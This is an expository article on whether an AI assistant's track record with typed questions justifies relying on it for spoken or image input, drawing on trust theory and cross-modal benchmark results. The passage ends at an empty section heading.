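# Relying on multimodal AI assistants whose behaviour differs between text, speech and images

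## Input channels and what would justify relying on an assistant

A multimodal assistant is an AI assistant, built on a language model, that accepts requests in more than one form, such as typed text, speech, or images like photographs and screenshots. Each form is an input channel, which researchers call a "modality", and an assistant can answer the same question differently when the channel changes. This is usually called cross-modal inconsistency. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) lists earlier studies that observed it in models that read images, in models that also take sound, and in documents that mix text with pictures.

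Suppose a bookkeeper has typed tax questions into such an assistant for six months and checked each answer against the official guidance. About 80% of the answers were right, which is good enough for a first pointer before she reads the rule herself. She has also learnt that the assistant is dependable on filing deadlines and poor on anything that spans two tax years. Now she starts asking the same kinds of question by voice, in the car between clients. Whether her six months of checking are any guide to the spoken answers depends partly on how the assistant is built.

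### How a request reaches the model

A language model computes on sequences of numerical vectors. When the bookkeeper types a sentence, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up one learned vector for each token. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. The same typed sentence always yields the same tokens.

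A language model looks up a vector for each text token, but an image must first go through a vision encoder, a separate neural network that turns the picture into a series of vectors. A small adapter then maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for text. In the small open model that the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) documents, the mapped vectors fill reserved positions in the input sequence, where word vectors would otherwise go. So a screenshot of a tax question arrives as vectors computed from pixels, and the model has to recover the words from them before it can answer.

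Speech reaches the language model in a similar way. In Qwen3.8-Omni, the software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. An audio encoder then compresses the chart to about one vector for every 160 milliseconds, so a ten-second question becomes about sixty vectors. The encoder is meant to capture how the recording sounds as well as the words in it. A model that takes in audio like this, without a separate transcription step, is called a native speech model.

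The alternative is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers it, and, where the product talks back, a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. *AuRA* (2026) notes that this design remains practical because it reuses mature recognisers, but that the transcript becomes a bottleneck because whatever the recogniser drops never reaches the language model. The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) also lists delay as a drawback. Delay matters most in a realtime voice system, which listens and answers aloud in live conversation and has little time to compute before it speaks.

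If the bookkeeper's app is a cascade, a speech recogniser turns her spoken question into text and passes it to a text model. If the transcript matches what she would have typed, and the same model receives it with the same settings, the assistant's record on her typed questions also applies to her spoken ones with almost no further argument. The main risk is a transcription error, which she can check for if the app displays the transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes such an error in a spoken question about a mountie at a subway. The recogniser transcribed "a mountie" as "Amante", which removed the only clue to Canada, and the system answered New York instead of Toronto.

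A native speech model produces no intermediate transcript for the bookkeeper to check, and its developers may not regard the channels as equal either. The Qwen Team started from an existing language model, fitted the encoders to it while keeping its parameters fixed, and then trained everything together. They list 201 languages and dialects for text and 113 for speech input. They also report that before the last stage of training, which rewarded consistency across channels, the model still handled spoken queries less well than typed ones. This doesn't show that the bookkeeper will get worse answers in the car, but it does make it less reassuring that the same model handles both speech and text.

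### Trust, reliance and warranted reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is exposed if it fails. Reliance is a behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or acting on an answer. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator can trust a machine and still leave it switched off because she has no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes too much effort for the job.

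Evidence on chatbots also suggests treating trust and checking separately. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable association between how much they said they trusted the answers and how regularly they said they checked them (a correlation of .01). The survey measured each attitude and habit with a single question, and most respondents were students, so it could have missed a weak link. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied nearly half a million exchanges between users and assistants, and point out that such logs show what a user wrote next but mostly not her beliefs or later decisions.

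Lee and See want trust to fit the machine. Part of that fit is functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust follows the abilities of a system's separate functions and modes, including its input channels. A person with low functional specificity holds one opinion of the whole system. For example, a bookkeeper might think "the assistant is good on deadlines" without considering whether she typed or spoke. She can then rely on a poor voice mode (misuse, in the vocabulary Lee and See adopt) or refuse a good one (disuse).

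Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a user's trust in a system is warranted when it is caused by the system's actual ability to do the job. The test is to change the ability and see whether the trust changes too. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but someone who trusts a model because of its interface would keep trusting it if its predictions got worse.

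Suppose an update damages the assistant's speech function but doesn't affect typing. The bookkeeper's confidence in the spoken answers came from typed answers, so it won't change until she starts checking what she hears. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, her trust in the voice channel was unwarranted even before the update, when the spoken answers may have been good. They accept the awkward consequence that trust in a capable system can be unwarranted even if the system never fails the user.

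Relying on an assistant is warranted when the available evidence supports the conclusion that it is good enough for a particular use under particular conditions. Eighty right answers in a hundred can justify using it for a first pointer but not filing a tax return based on its answer alone. Jacovi and colleagues hold that people trust a system to keep a particular "contract" in a particular context. They give the example of a medical classifier that does well on samples resembling its training data and badly on others, although the task looks the same. A track record is therefore useful evidence only to the extent that its cases resemble the cases to come. A pleasant, fluent reply is not evidence of this kind, although *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) argues that much of people's trust in chatbots comes from fluency and social cues.

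### The inference from typing to speaking

Inferring that an assistant will be reliable in speech because it was reliable in text assumes that, for the sort of question being asked, speaking instead of typing makes no difference large enough to matter. The typed record supports the claim that the assistant answered typed questions of that sort well enough, but it contains no evidence for this assumption.

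Whether the missing premise holds, that a model's channels are equivalent, depends on the task as well as the model. It might hold for questions about filing deadlines, where a speech recogniser can mishear a word or two without harm, but not for questions full of suppliers' names and account numbers. It might also hold for the answers an assistant gives but not for the requests it refuses. So nobody can establish the premise once for all uses of a model.

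There are two main ways to support the premise. One is the argument from construction already given for cascades, which depends on the accuracy of the transcripts and on the assumption that the text model behind the voice is the one the user knows. The other is to give the assistant matched items, which are test questions with the same content presented through two or more channels, and compare the results.

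Agreement between channels proves very little by itself, because a model can be wrong in all of them. Billa compared Ultravox, a native speech model, with a cascade built on the same language model. On a task of sorting spoken news items by topic, when both systems were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors the transcription was correct, so the fault lay in the language model and affected both systems. Consistency is a reason to expect similar accuracy in another channel, whether that accuracy is good or bad. It can complete the bookkeeper's argument only because she has already checked the typed answers.

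The other objection is that consistency between channels is unnecessary. If a tester asks the assistant several hundred representative spoken questions and it answers 95% of them correctly, that result justifies relying on it by voice for uses where 95% is enough, regardless of how it handles typed questions. I think this is right too, and that testing the channel directly is better whenever it is practical. Inference across channels is for the much more common situation in which the evidence comes from one channel and the assistant is about to be used in another.

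Comparing an assistant's answers across channels is still somewhat useful even when each channel has its own track record. If a question has only one right answer and the assistant gives two different answers, at least one is wrong, and the user can tell this without knowing the right one. The bookkeeper can use this check on the road, where she has no way to look up the rule.

### Equal scores and equal answers

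A difference between channels can mean three separate things. The first is the accuracy gap, which is the difference in the overall share of correct answers between two channels. The second is a difference in the answers to particular questions, measured by cross-channel agreement, the share of matched items on which the model gives the same answer in every channel tested. The third is a difference that should exist, because a voice or a picture can carry information that the typed words leave out.

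An assistant can be equally accurate in text and speech and still often give different answers in the two channels. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 matched questions correctly when they are typed and 80 when they are spoken, and each question has one right answer. If it gets the same 20 questions wrong in both channels, it is right in both on 80. If the two sets of 20 don't overlap, it is right in both on only 60. Its answers differ on every question it gets right in only one channel, and may also differ on questions it gets wrong in both.

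| Right in both | Right only when typed | Right only when spoken | Wrong in both | Cross-channel agreement | Typed-right answers that are also right when spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60% | 75% |
| 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64–68% | 80% |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70–80% | 87.5% |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80–100% | 100% |

Agreement can therefore range from 60% to 100% while the accuracy gap stays at zero. If success in one channel were unrelated to success in the other, we would expect the row with 64, since 80% of 80 is 64. In that case, a correct answer to a typed question would not help the bookkeeper predict whether the assistant will get the same question right aloud.

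If two channels have accuracies p and q, written as fractions, they agree on at most 1 minus the gap between p and q, and on at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that sum is negative). Two channels at 95% must therefore agree on at least 90% of items, while two at 50% need not agree on any. The difference between equal scores and equal answers matters most on tasks where the model's accuracy is middling, and matters less as accuracy approaches 100%.

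In practice, too, a model can score about the same in each format but often give different answers to the same problem. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave models small systems of equations as text, as an image, and as a mixture of the two. One model, Qwen-2.5 (7B), scored 48.0%, 48.7% and 46.0%, but gave the same answer in all three versions on only 24.7% of the problems.

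Which measure the bookkeeper needs depends on what she learned in her six months. If she learned only how often the assistant is right overall, and her spoken questions are a similar mix, a small accuracy gap between text and speech is enough, because she will be right about as often as before. But she also learned to believe the assistant on deadlines and doubt it on questions that span tax years. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Equal totals don't show that the pattern is the same in speech. The assistant could get worse on deadlines and better on two-year questions while still scoring 80, and she would then believe and doubt it in the wrong cases.

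Differences that ought to exist need separate treatment, because both measures can count them as faults. Some come from delivery, which is what a voice conveys beyond the words, such as tone, distress, accent or sarcasm. A sarcastic tone, for example, can reverse the meaning of "Wonderful, another audit". Billa gives a way to identify the tasks where delivery matters. The "acoustic surplus" of a task is the information about the correct response that is present in the sound but missing from the transcript. It is calculated as I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), where A is the audio, T is its transcript, Y is the correct response, and I is mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus should be close to zero for factual questions or sorting news by topic, and well above zero for recognising emotion or sarcasm.

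When a speaker's voice adds almost nothing to the words, as with most of the bookkeeper's tax questions, it is fair to demand that an assistant answer the typed and spoken versions the same way. When the voice adds a lot, as in calls to a crisis line, the two versions do not really have the same content, and a model that answered both identically would be ignoring evidence.

### How often the model disagrees with itself

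Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same typed question can get different answers on two tries. Before attributing a changed answer to the channel, an evaluator therefore also needs to know the model's repeat disagreement, which is how often it gives contradictory answers to the same input in the same channel. If repeat disagreement is 10% for both typed and spoken questions, about 10% of typed answers will contradict the spoken ones even if the channel has no effect.

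Disagreement between a model's answers to typed and spoken versions of a question indicates a difference between the channels only to the extent that it exceeds the average disagreement between repeated runs within each channel. For a given question, let p(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a when the question is typed, and q(a) the probability when it is spoken. If the runs are independent, two typed runs disagree with probability 1 − Σp(a)², two spoken runs with probability 1 − Σq(a)², and a typed and a spoken run with probability 1 − Σp(a)q(a), where each sum is over all possible answers. Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves ½Σ(p(a) − q(a))², which is never negative and is zero only when the model answers with the same probabilities in both channels.

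*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses "modality" to mean the route by which a typed question reaches the model, either the programming interface that developers use or the ordinary chat window. It compared how often answers disagreed between the two routes with how often they disagreed between repeated runs on the same route. On BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, with web search off, repeated runs disagreed 8.9% of the time through the programming interface and 10% of the time in the chat window. Answers from different routes disagreed 13% of the time. Going by the repeated runs, about 9.5 points of that 13% would have occurred without a change of route, which leaves about 3.5 to explain. A reader who saw only the 13% would attribute all of it to the route.

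Testers often try to remove the noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. This works better for some systems than for others. The *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found three commercial model services close to deterministic at that setting. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran AI agents ten times on the same tasks, found that success rates still varied between runs at temperature zero. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), reruns of an AI grader at temperature zero matched on 96.7% and 93.3% of its verdicts. Some models do not offer the setting; *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users choose a temperature. The only safe course is to run the same items repeatedly on the system in question, in each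 channel, and measure how often the answers disagree. Van Sprang and colleagues also ran their models at temperature zero, so some noise may remain in their figures, but noise of a few points could hardly explain a model changing its answer on three-quarters of the problems.

A comparison between input channels should count differences in the answers, not in the wording. A spoken reply of "the end of January" agrees with a typed reply of "31 January". *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that one model, asked repeatedly for the same program, produced between 6 and 11 different versions per experiment, all of them correct.

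On the input side, however, wording matters a good deal. The noise audit and the backtesting study both found that rephrasing a prompt without altering its meaning changed results more than rerunning the same prompt. People seldom say a question the way they would type it. The bookkeeper types a few keywords at her desk and asks a rambling question in the car, so a difference between the answers may have nothing to do with the use of speech. To find out, she would have to speak the exact words she typed, and repeat the test more than once in both speech and text.

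## The same content as text, image or recorded sound

The bookkeeper can't test her assistant on matched items from the driver's seat, but researchers can. Most of their studies compare typed questions with pictures of the same questions. Van Sprang and colleagues describe two early attempts. Zhang and colleagues used many existing question sets but tested only one model, GPT-4V. Omni×R (2024) added audio and video versions but covered only closed commercial models. Neither study checked whether the model could read the words in the picture. A model that mistakes a 7 for a 1 will get the pictured question wrong. A sharper picture would fix that error, and researchers can learn little from it about how the model handles what it has read.

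### Checking that the model can read the question

Van Sprang and colleagues built a benchmark called REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests) that tests reading separately from answering. Each question comes as typed text, as a picture of the whole question in black letters on white at 200 dots per inch, and in a mixed form with part of the question as a picture and the rest typed. In a separate request, the model must copy out the words in the picture without answering. The main results for each model include only the questions where its copy matched the original in every letter and digit.

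Three of the four question sets already existed: MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems with open answers). Van Sprang and colleagues dropped questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained mathematical typesetting. Training data may have included these questions as typed text, which would favour the text form, so the researchers also wrote SOEBENCH, a new set of 150 puzzles with three, four or five unknowns. Each puzzle gives equations such as 2A + B = 15, in which each letter stands for a whole number from 1 to 9. The model must find the value of a final expression such as 3B − A + 2C. These puzzles contain very little that could be misread, and 11 of the 15 models copied all 150 perfectly.

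Leaving out the questions a model had miscopied raised its average agreement between forms by at most 1.6 percentage points, and made no difference for GPT-5-mini. So misreading explains little of what REST found. The check could miss some misreadings, since a model that copies a question correctly in one request could still misread it in the next, when it also has to solve it.

### Two rates on a toy example

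REST reports two main rates. The Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) is cross-channel agreement over three forms:

RER = (questions with the same answer in all three forms) ÷ (all questions)

The Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) considers only questions that the model can solve in some form:

CFR = (questions right in one or two forms, but not all three) ÷ (questions right in at least one form)

Suppose a model answers five questions like this:

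| Question | Correct answer | Text | Image | Mixed | Same answer? | Forms right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | yes | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 | no | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 15 | no | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | yes | 0 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 28 | 33 | no | 0 |

The answers match on questions 1 and 4, so the RER is 2/5, or 40%. The model solved questions 1, 2 and 3 in at least one form but failed on 2 and 3 in another, so the CFR is 2/3, or 67%. Question 4 raises the RER even though the model never got it right. Question 5 lowers the RER but doesn't affect the CFR.

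### What the 15 models did

Averaged over the four question sets, the RER ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. GPT-5-mini's CFR averaged 8.7%, meaning that of the questions it solved in at least one form, it failed 8.7% in another. Its CFR was 6.4% on ARC and 13.3% on MMLU, the lowest and highest of the four sets.

Most models did better with typed questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% on typed MMLU questions and 77.0% on the same questions as images. But InternVL3 (14B) did about equally well either way.

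The published rates also yield a number closer to what the bookkeeper needs. Multiplying 1 − CFR by the share of questions solved in at least one form gives the share solved in all three. Dividing that by typed accuracy gives the proportion of correct typed answers that stay correct in both other forms. For MMLU, the results are:

| Model | Right as text | Right as image | Right in all three forms | Typed-right answers that stay right in both other forms |
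|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 87.8% | 81% | 91% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 82.9% | 83.0% | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% | 77.0% | 68% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 47.0% | 31.4% | 8% | 17% |

InternVL3 has practically no accuracy gap between forms, yet it got about one in nine of the questions it answered correctly when typed wrong in at least one other form. Phi-4's success on a typed question hardly predicted its success on the same question in other forms. Of the questions it answered correctly when typed, it answered 17% correctly in every other form too, compared with the roughly 14% expected if its success in each form were unrelated to its success in the others.

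For these figures, Van Sprang and colleagues asked every model to think step by step in its reply, but they ran GPT-5-mini at minimal reasoning effort and switched off extended thinking in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These three models might give more consistent answers across formats with more reasoning enabled. Size helped only slightly, with the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 reaching an RER of 80.8%, against 78.4% for the 14-billion version.

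### Weak models and noisy models

Some of the high inconsistency implied by an RER of 7% is an effect of the scoring, because wrong answers match by chance more often on some tasks than on others. A model that guesses at random among four options will give the same answer in all three forms one time in 16. With yes-or-no questions it will do so one time in four, and with open numerical answers almost never.

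Phi-4's results on SOEBENCH show how large this effect can be. It solved 13.3% of the puzzles as text, 13.3% in mixed form and 17.3% as images, with an RER of 1.3%, or 2 puzzles out of 150. The published rates imply that it solved 44 puzzles in at least one form and 2 in all three. Those 2 account for all of its agreement, because it never gave the same wrong answer three times on the 106 puzzles it got wrong in every form. If it had done so on all 106, its RER would have been 72%, without solving any more puzzles. DeepSeek-Tiny, at the bottom of the ranking, solved one puzzle as text and none in the other forms, and its RER on that set was zero.

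The same arithmetic changes how to read the Qwen-2.5 (7B) result, in which the model gave the same answer in all three forms on only 24.7% of the puzzles, despite nearly equal scores. It solved 37 puzzles in all three forms, 70 in one or two, and 43 in none. The 70 matter a lot to someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because its answer was right in one form and wrong in another. Differences among its answers to the 43 matter little, since all of those answers were wrong.

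The CFR leaves out the questions a model can't solve at all, but it too rises as accuracy falls. If a model's mistakes were random and unrelated to the form of the question, its CFR would be about 14% at 95% accuracy and about 86% at 50% accuracy. A high CFR therefore does not by itself show that the model handles images differently from text.

Van Sprang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so REST does not measure how often a model changes its answer when it gets the same puzzle twice in the same form. This matters most for the best models, whose answers seldom differ between forms. On the 150 puzzles, GPT-5-mini made 2 mistakes in text form, 7 in mixed form and 4 in image form. These 13 mistakes fell on 12 different puzzles, which is about what we would expect if the mistakes were unrelated. Repeating the puzzles in the same form might have produced a similar number of mistakes.

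A reworded typed version would be another useful control. Without it, REST shows that answers depend on presentation, but not how much of that effect comes from pictures in particular.

### Resolution, colour and font

The text in a photographed letter can be blurry, small or in an odd typeface, and REST+ tests some of these differences. It presents each of 1,085 MMLU questions as text and as ten images. Nine of the images cover every combination of three fonts and three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 DPI), and the tenth uses coloured text.

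The best RER on REST+ was 72.1%, for InternVL3 (14B), and GPT-5-mini fell to 67.6%. REST+ compares up to eleven presentations, while REST compares three. Van Sprang and colleagues give the formula only for three, but if all eleven must agree, a lower score is inevitable. GPT-5-mini's RER on MMLU in the three-form test was 85.8%, which would fit a 5% chance of straying from its usual answer each time. With the same 5% chance, all eleven presentations would agree on about 57% of questions. GPT-5-mini did better than that, so its lower score on REST+ is not evidence that the new fonts and blur made the images harder.

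Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 94.3% of the questions perfectly at 200 DPI but only 57.4% at 50 DPI, and its accuracy on all questions fell from 83.8% to 73.4%. Nearly all of that drop came from misreading, since accuracy on the questions it had copied correctly fell only from 83.6% to 82.1%. GPT-5-mini lost 3.5 points at 50 DPI even on correctly copied questions. Some of that loss could come from selection, because the set of questions a model can read at low resolution differs from the set it can read at high resolution.

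Van Sprang and colleagues also report that models often score higher with coloured text than with black, and that every model did better in at least one colour. The evidence for this is weak. Each question appeared in just one of six colours, so a colour's score covers about 180 questions while the score for black covers all 1,085. With 180 questions and accuracy near 85%, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so at least one of the six colours will usually score higher than black by luck. GPT-5-mini scored 87.5% with black text, 89.9% with yellow and 80.4% with blue. Most of the stronger models also did relatively badly on the blue questions, which might have been harder.

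In van Sprang and colleagues' REST+, changing the font usually made a difference of less than two points. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found differences of up to 47 points between typefaces in *Reading, Not Thinking*. They suggest the results differ because their study measured accuracy and REST+ measured consistency, but van Sprang and colleagues also measured accuracy by font. The choice of fonts is a more likely explanation. Sun and colleagues' largest losses came from imitation handwriting, while van Sprang and colleagues used three fonts that they had checked by eye for legibility. The handwriting result is more relevant to someone photographing a supplier's handwritten note.

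### Changing the order

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested whether models change their answers when the same material appears in a different order. The tests, run in May 2026, covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5. They asked each question with the material in six orders, shuffling answer options, text passages, ranked documents, sets of images, or sequences that mixed text with images. They counted a question as a flip if the six answers were not all the same.

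Averaged over the models, flip rates ranged from 24% for sets of images to 50% for mixed sequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped least, at 13.4% on average, but still flipped on 25% of the mixed items. An AI grader judged the mixed items, which adds some error. In a check on the Gemini models that allowed direct comparison with reference answers, the grader's flip rate was 5 to 11 percentage points too high.

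Unlike REST, this study controls for repeat disagreement, though only for two Gemini models. Paruchuri and colleagues sent the same question in the same order six times at temperature zero. On a set of medical image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of items without reordering and 10% with it. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 10% and 14%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order appeared without any reordering. On a set of medical text questions, the repeat rates were 11% for Pro and 15% for Flash. Six runs offer more chances to disagree than REST's three forms, so these rates can't be applied directly to REST. But they make it hard to attribute an 8.7% failure rate to the input channel when nobody has measured how often answers change on repeats of the same input.

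The study also shows how easily items that look matched can differ in meaning. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded 52 of the 70 questions in one image set because the question or its options referred to positions, such as "the second image", so shuffling the images would have changed the correct answer.

When testers move evidence from text into an image, they often also change its position in the prompt, so an effect of order can be mistaken for a preference for text or images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) checks for this by giving 13 models an image and a text that conflict and counting how often the models' preference changes when the two swap places.

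### Transcribing first, then solving

Van Sprang and colleagues had models turn the picture into text before answering, which could help a model that is better at typed questions. The results depended on the model and the task. Qwen-2.5 (32B) gained 10.1 points on the equation puzzles but lost 3.5 on MMLU. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 9.1 points on the word problems and lost 5.3 on the puzzles. GPT-5-mini gained about a point on each set. InternVL3 (2B) fell from 33.3% to 9.3% on the puzzles.

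Sun and colleagues tested two versions of the remedy. In the one-pass version, the model transcribes and answers in the same reply. In the two-pass version, it only transcribes, and the researchers send the transcript back as a new typed question. The one-pass version sharply lowered the scores of several open models. InternVL3-8B scored 0.37% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. A score that low must mean that the model failed to give an answer the scoring could recognise, perhaps because it stopped after the transcription.

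The two-pass version raised the same model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 42.5% with the image to 87.9%. But it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 96.5% to 68.2%, and several models scored zero on programming tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that the transcripts of programs lost the indentation and spacing that the code needs. The quality of a model's transcripts, measured by word errors, also correlated only weakly with its accuracy on images (0.24). That measure counts all word errors equally, although one wrong operator can ruin an equation and a dozen misspelt words in a story do no harm.

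A bookkeeper who asks the assistant to "read out the invoice first" may not get a better answer, but she does get a transcript to compare with the invoice. A cascaded speech system, which transcribes speech before answering, similarly produces a transcript she can compare with the recording.

### Real pages, photographs and pictures of things

Pictures of neatly typeset questions are the easiest case for image input. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 scored nearly as well on such pictures as on text, with 90.9% against 92.3% on MMLU and 80.1% against 81.3% on graduate-level science questions. It did slightly better with images on arithmetic. Some open models did far worse with images. Qwen3-VL-8B's arithmetic score dropped from 93.6% with text to 30.7% with images. Sun and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to models skipping the working. In their error analysis, replies to images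 were 5 to 19 times shorter than replies to text.

However, a small change in the set-up can create a large gap between text and image scores. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95.1% on the arithmetic problems as text and 94.9% when both the instructions and the problem were in the image. It scored 4.5% when the instructions were typed and only the problem was in the image. A tester who tried only that last arrangement would have concluded that the model could not do arithmetic from images.

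Sun and colleagues also used real documents, and whether text or images led to higher scores depended on the source. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with text and 77.3% with images of the pages. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it scored 97.5% with text and 71.7% with screenshots that included the instructions. Sun and colleagues think models do well on pages from papers because they saw many such pages in training. They turned only the relevant pages into images, which could also have made those questions easier.

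Photographs of objects are harder for AI models to interpret than photographs of words. Van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether a bishop could take a pawn. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% correctly when it received the position as a list of pieces, 94.0% with a drawn diagram and 61.5% with a photograph of a board. Guessing would score around 50%. The diagram and the photograph are both images, but good results with one are almost no evidence that a model will do well with the other.

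In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced some words in MMLU questions, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with pictures of those things and left the rest as text. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average. The models included versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. The smallest loss was 4.2 points, for Gemini 3 Flash, and the largest was 47.4. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others.

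In one control, adding blank white images to the typed question changed accuracy by no more than a point, so the extra input did not cause the drop. In another, replacing the words with pictures of the same words lowered accuracy much less than replacing them with pictures of things, so the difficulty is mostly in working out what a picture stands for.

Some of that difficulty comes from ambiguous pictures, so the gap does not measure only weakness in the models. Two people who had to pick the intended word from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time. A question contained 4.6 pictures on average, so if their mistakes were independent, they would have identified every picture in only about 64% of questions. However, context would help both people and models, and not every picture is essential.

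The choice of questions also affects the gap. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered correctly as text, correctly when captions replaced the pictures, and incorrectly with the key words removed. When they rebuilt the test using GPT-5-mini to select the questions, Gemini 3 Flash's loss rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's from 5.7 to 8.1. The ranking of the nine models they rechecked stayed the same, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how much accuracy a user will lose.

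Hua and colleagues also compared their results with SEAM, a benchmark that presents chess, chemistry, music and graph problems as symbols and as images. Among the eight models tested on both benchmarks, those that were more accurate on one tended to be more accurate on the other, but the sizes of their gaps between formats were not correlated (−0.03). Eight models is a small sample, but a small gap on one kind of image still looks like a poor reason to expect a small gap on another. Someone who wants to photograph invoices would do better to test the assistant with photographs of invoices.

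### Sounds

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended matched testing to recorded sound. Each multiple-choice question presents a context in one channel and four options in another, which gives six directions among text, vision and audio. A model might be given a dog's bark and choose among four pictures, or be given a picture of a dog and choose among four recordings. The benchmark has 10,220 items, each presented in all six directions, for a total of 61,320 questions. They cover recognising things, locating them in space, following events in time, language, and outside knowledge such as naming a singer.

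Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model that could take all three channels:

| Context → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| Text → vision | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| Audio → text | 71.0% | 92.4% |
| Text → audio | 64.4% | 91.1% |
| Vision → audio | 60.8% | 86.4% |
| Audio → vision | 58.9% | 91.5% |

Wang and colleagues summarise the difference between text and audio for this model as −49, the sum of two accuracy gaps. Accuracy falls by 20.9 points when sound replaces a text context and the options are pictures, and by 27.8 points when sound replaces text options and the context is a picture. The average loss is about 24 points. People lose about 5 points by the same calculation, so the recordings themselves account for only a small part of the model's loss.

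Performance also depends on whether the image is the context or one of the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher at choosing the right text for an image than at choosing the right image for a text. So an assistant that describes receipts well won't necessarily be as good at finding the right receipt among several.

The kind of task also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 89.3% on questions about outside knowledge but only 50.1% on spatial questions, such as which way a vehicle is moving in a stereo recording. Adding sound to vision raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points and lowered that of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash by 5.4 points.

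XModBench compares accuracy across the six directions but doesn't report cross-channel agreement. Its text versions also have a built-in advantage, because the label "dog barking" already identifies a sound that a model would have to recognise in a recording.

Most of the sounds are not spoken requests either. They include rain, violins, traffic and tennis shots, though some tasks do use speech. Wang and colleagues note that models whose audio training consisted mostly of speech do markedly worse on other sounds. The 24-point loss is an average over all these recordings, so it is a poor estimate of what the bookkeeper would lose by asking her tax questions aloud.

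## The same request typed and spoken to one model

To find out what the bookkeeper would lose by speaking instead of typing, an experimenter has to give the same model the same words in both forms. A voice product may run a different model from the typed one, in which case a worse answer may have nothing to do with sound. Experimenters usually have software read the questions aloud, since hiring people to record thousands of them would be slow and expensive.

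### Interrupted calls

*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI voice agents recover when a caller interrupts. An agent might be listing the documents for an insurance claim when the caller remembers she gave the wrong address. The agent should accept the correction, avoid repeating what she has already heard, and carry on from the right step. The benchmark has 45 invented conversations containing 428 interruptions, set in ten kinds of business. A synthetic voice speaks the caller's lines, and a speech recogniser checks that the words came out correctly.

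An AI judge scores each reply on task fulfilment and recovery quality. Task fulfilment is the share of interruptions at which the judge prefers the model's reply to one from an older model, GPT-4o Audio. Recovery quality is the share at which the reply meets all of the two to four conditions written for that interruption. Each model went through the whole set three times. Human raters agreed with the judge slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

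Salimi and colleagues then replaced the recordings with transcripts for 15 model configurations (models with particular settings, such as extended reasoning switched on) and changed nothing else. Six configurations of Google's Gemini did almost as well with audio as with text, scoring 0.7 percentage points lower on task fulfilment and 0.1 points lower on recovery quality. Nine configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored 7.9 and 6.2 points lower with audio. None of the 15 did better with audio than with text.

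Salimi and colleagues conclude that closed models show no gap between audio and text, but their evidence comes only from Google's models. The comparison excludes OpenAI's voice models because they don't accept a request in text alone. As conversations grew longer, the open-weight models' performance also fell about three times as fast as the closed models'. That result covers audio only, so the input channel may not be the cause.

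### Showing that two channels are equivalent

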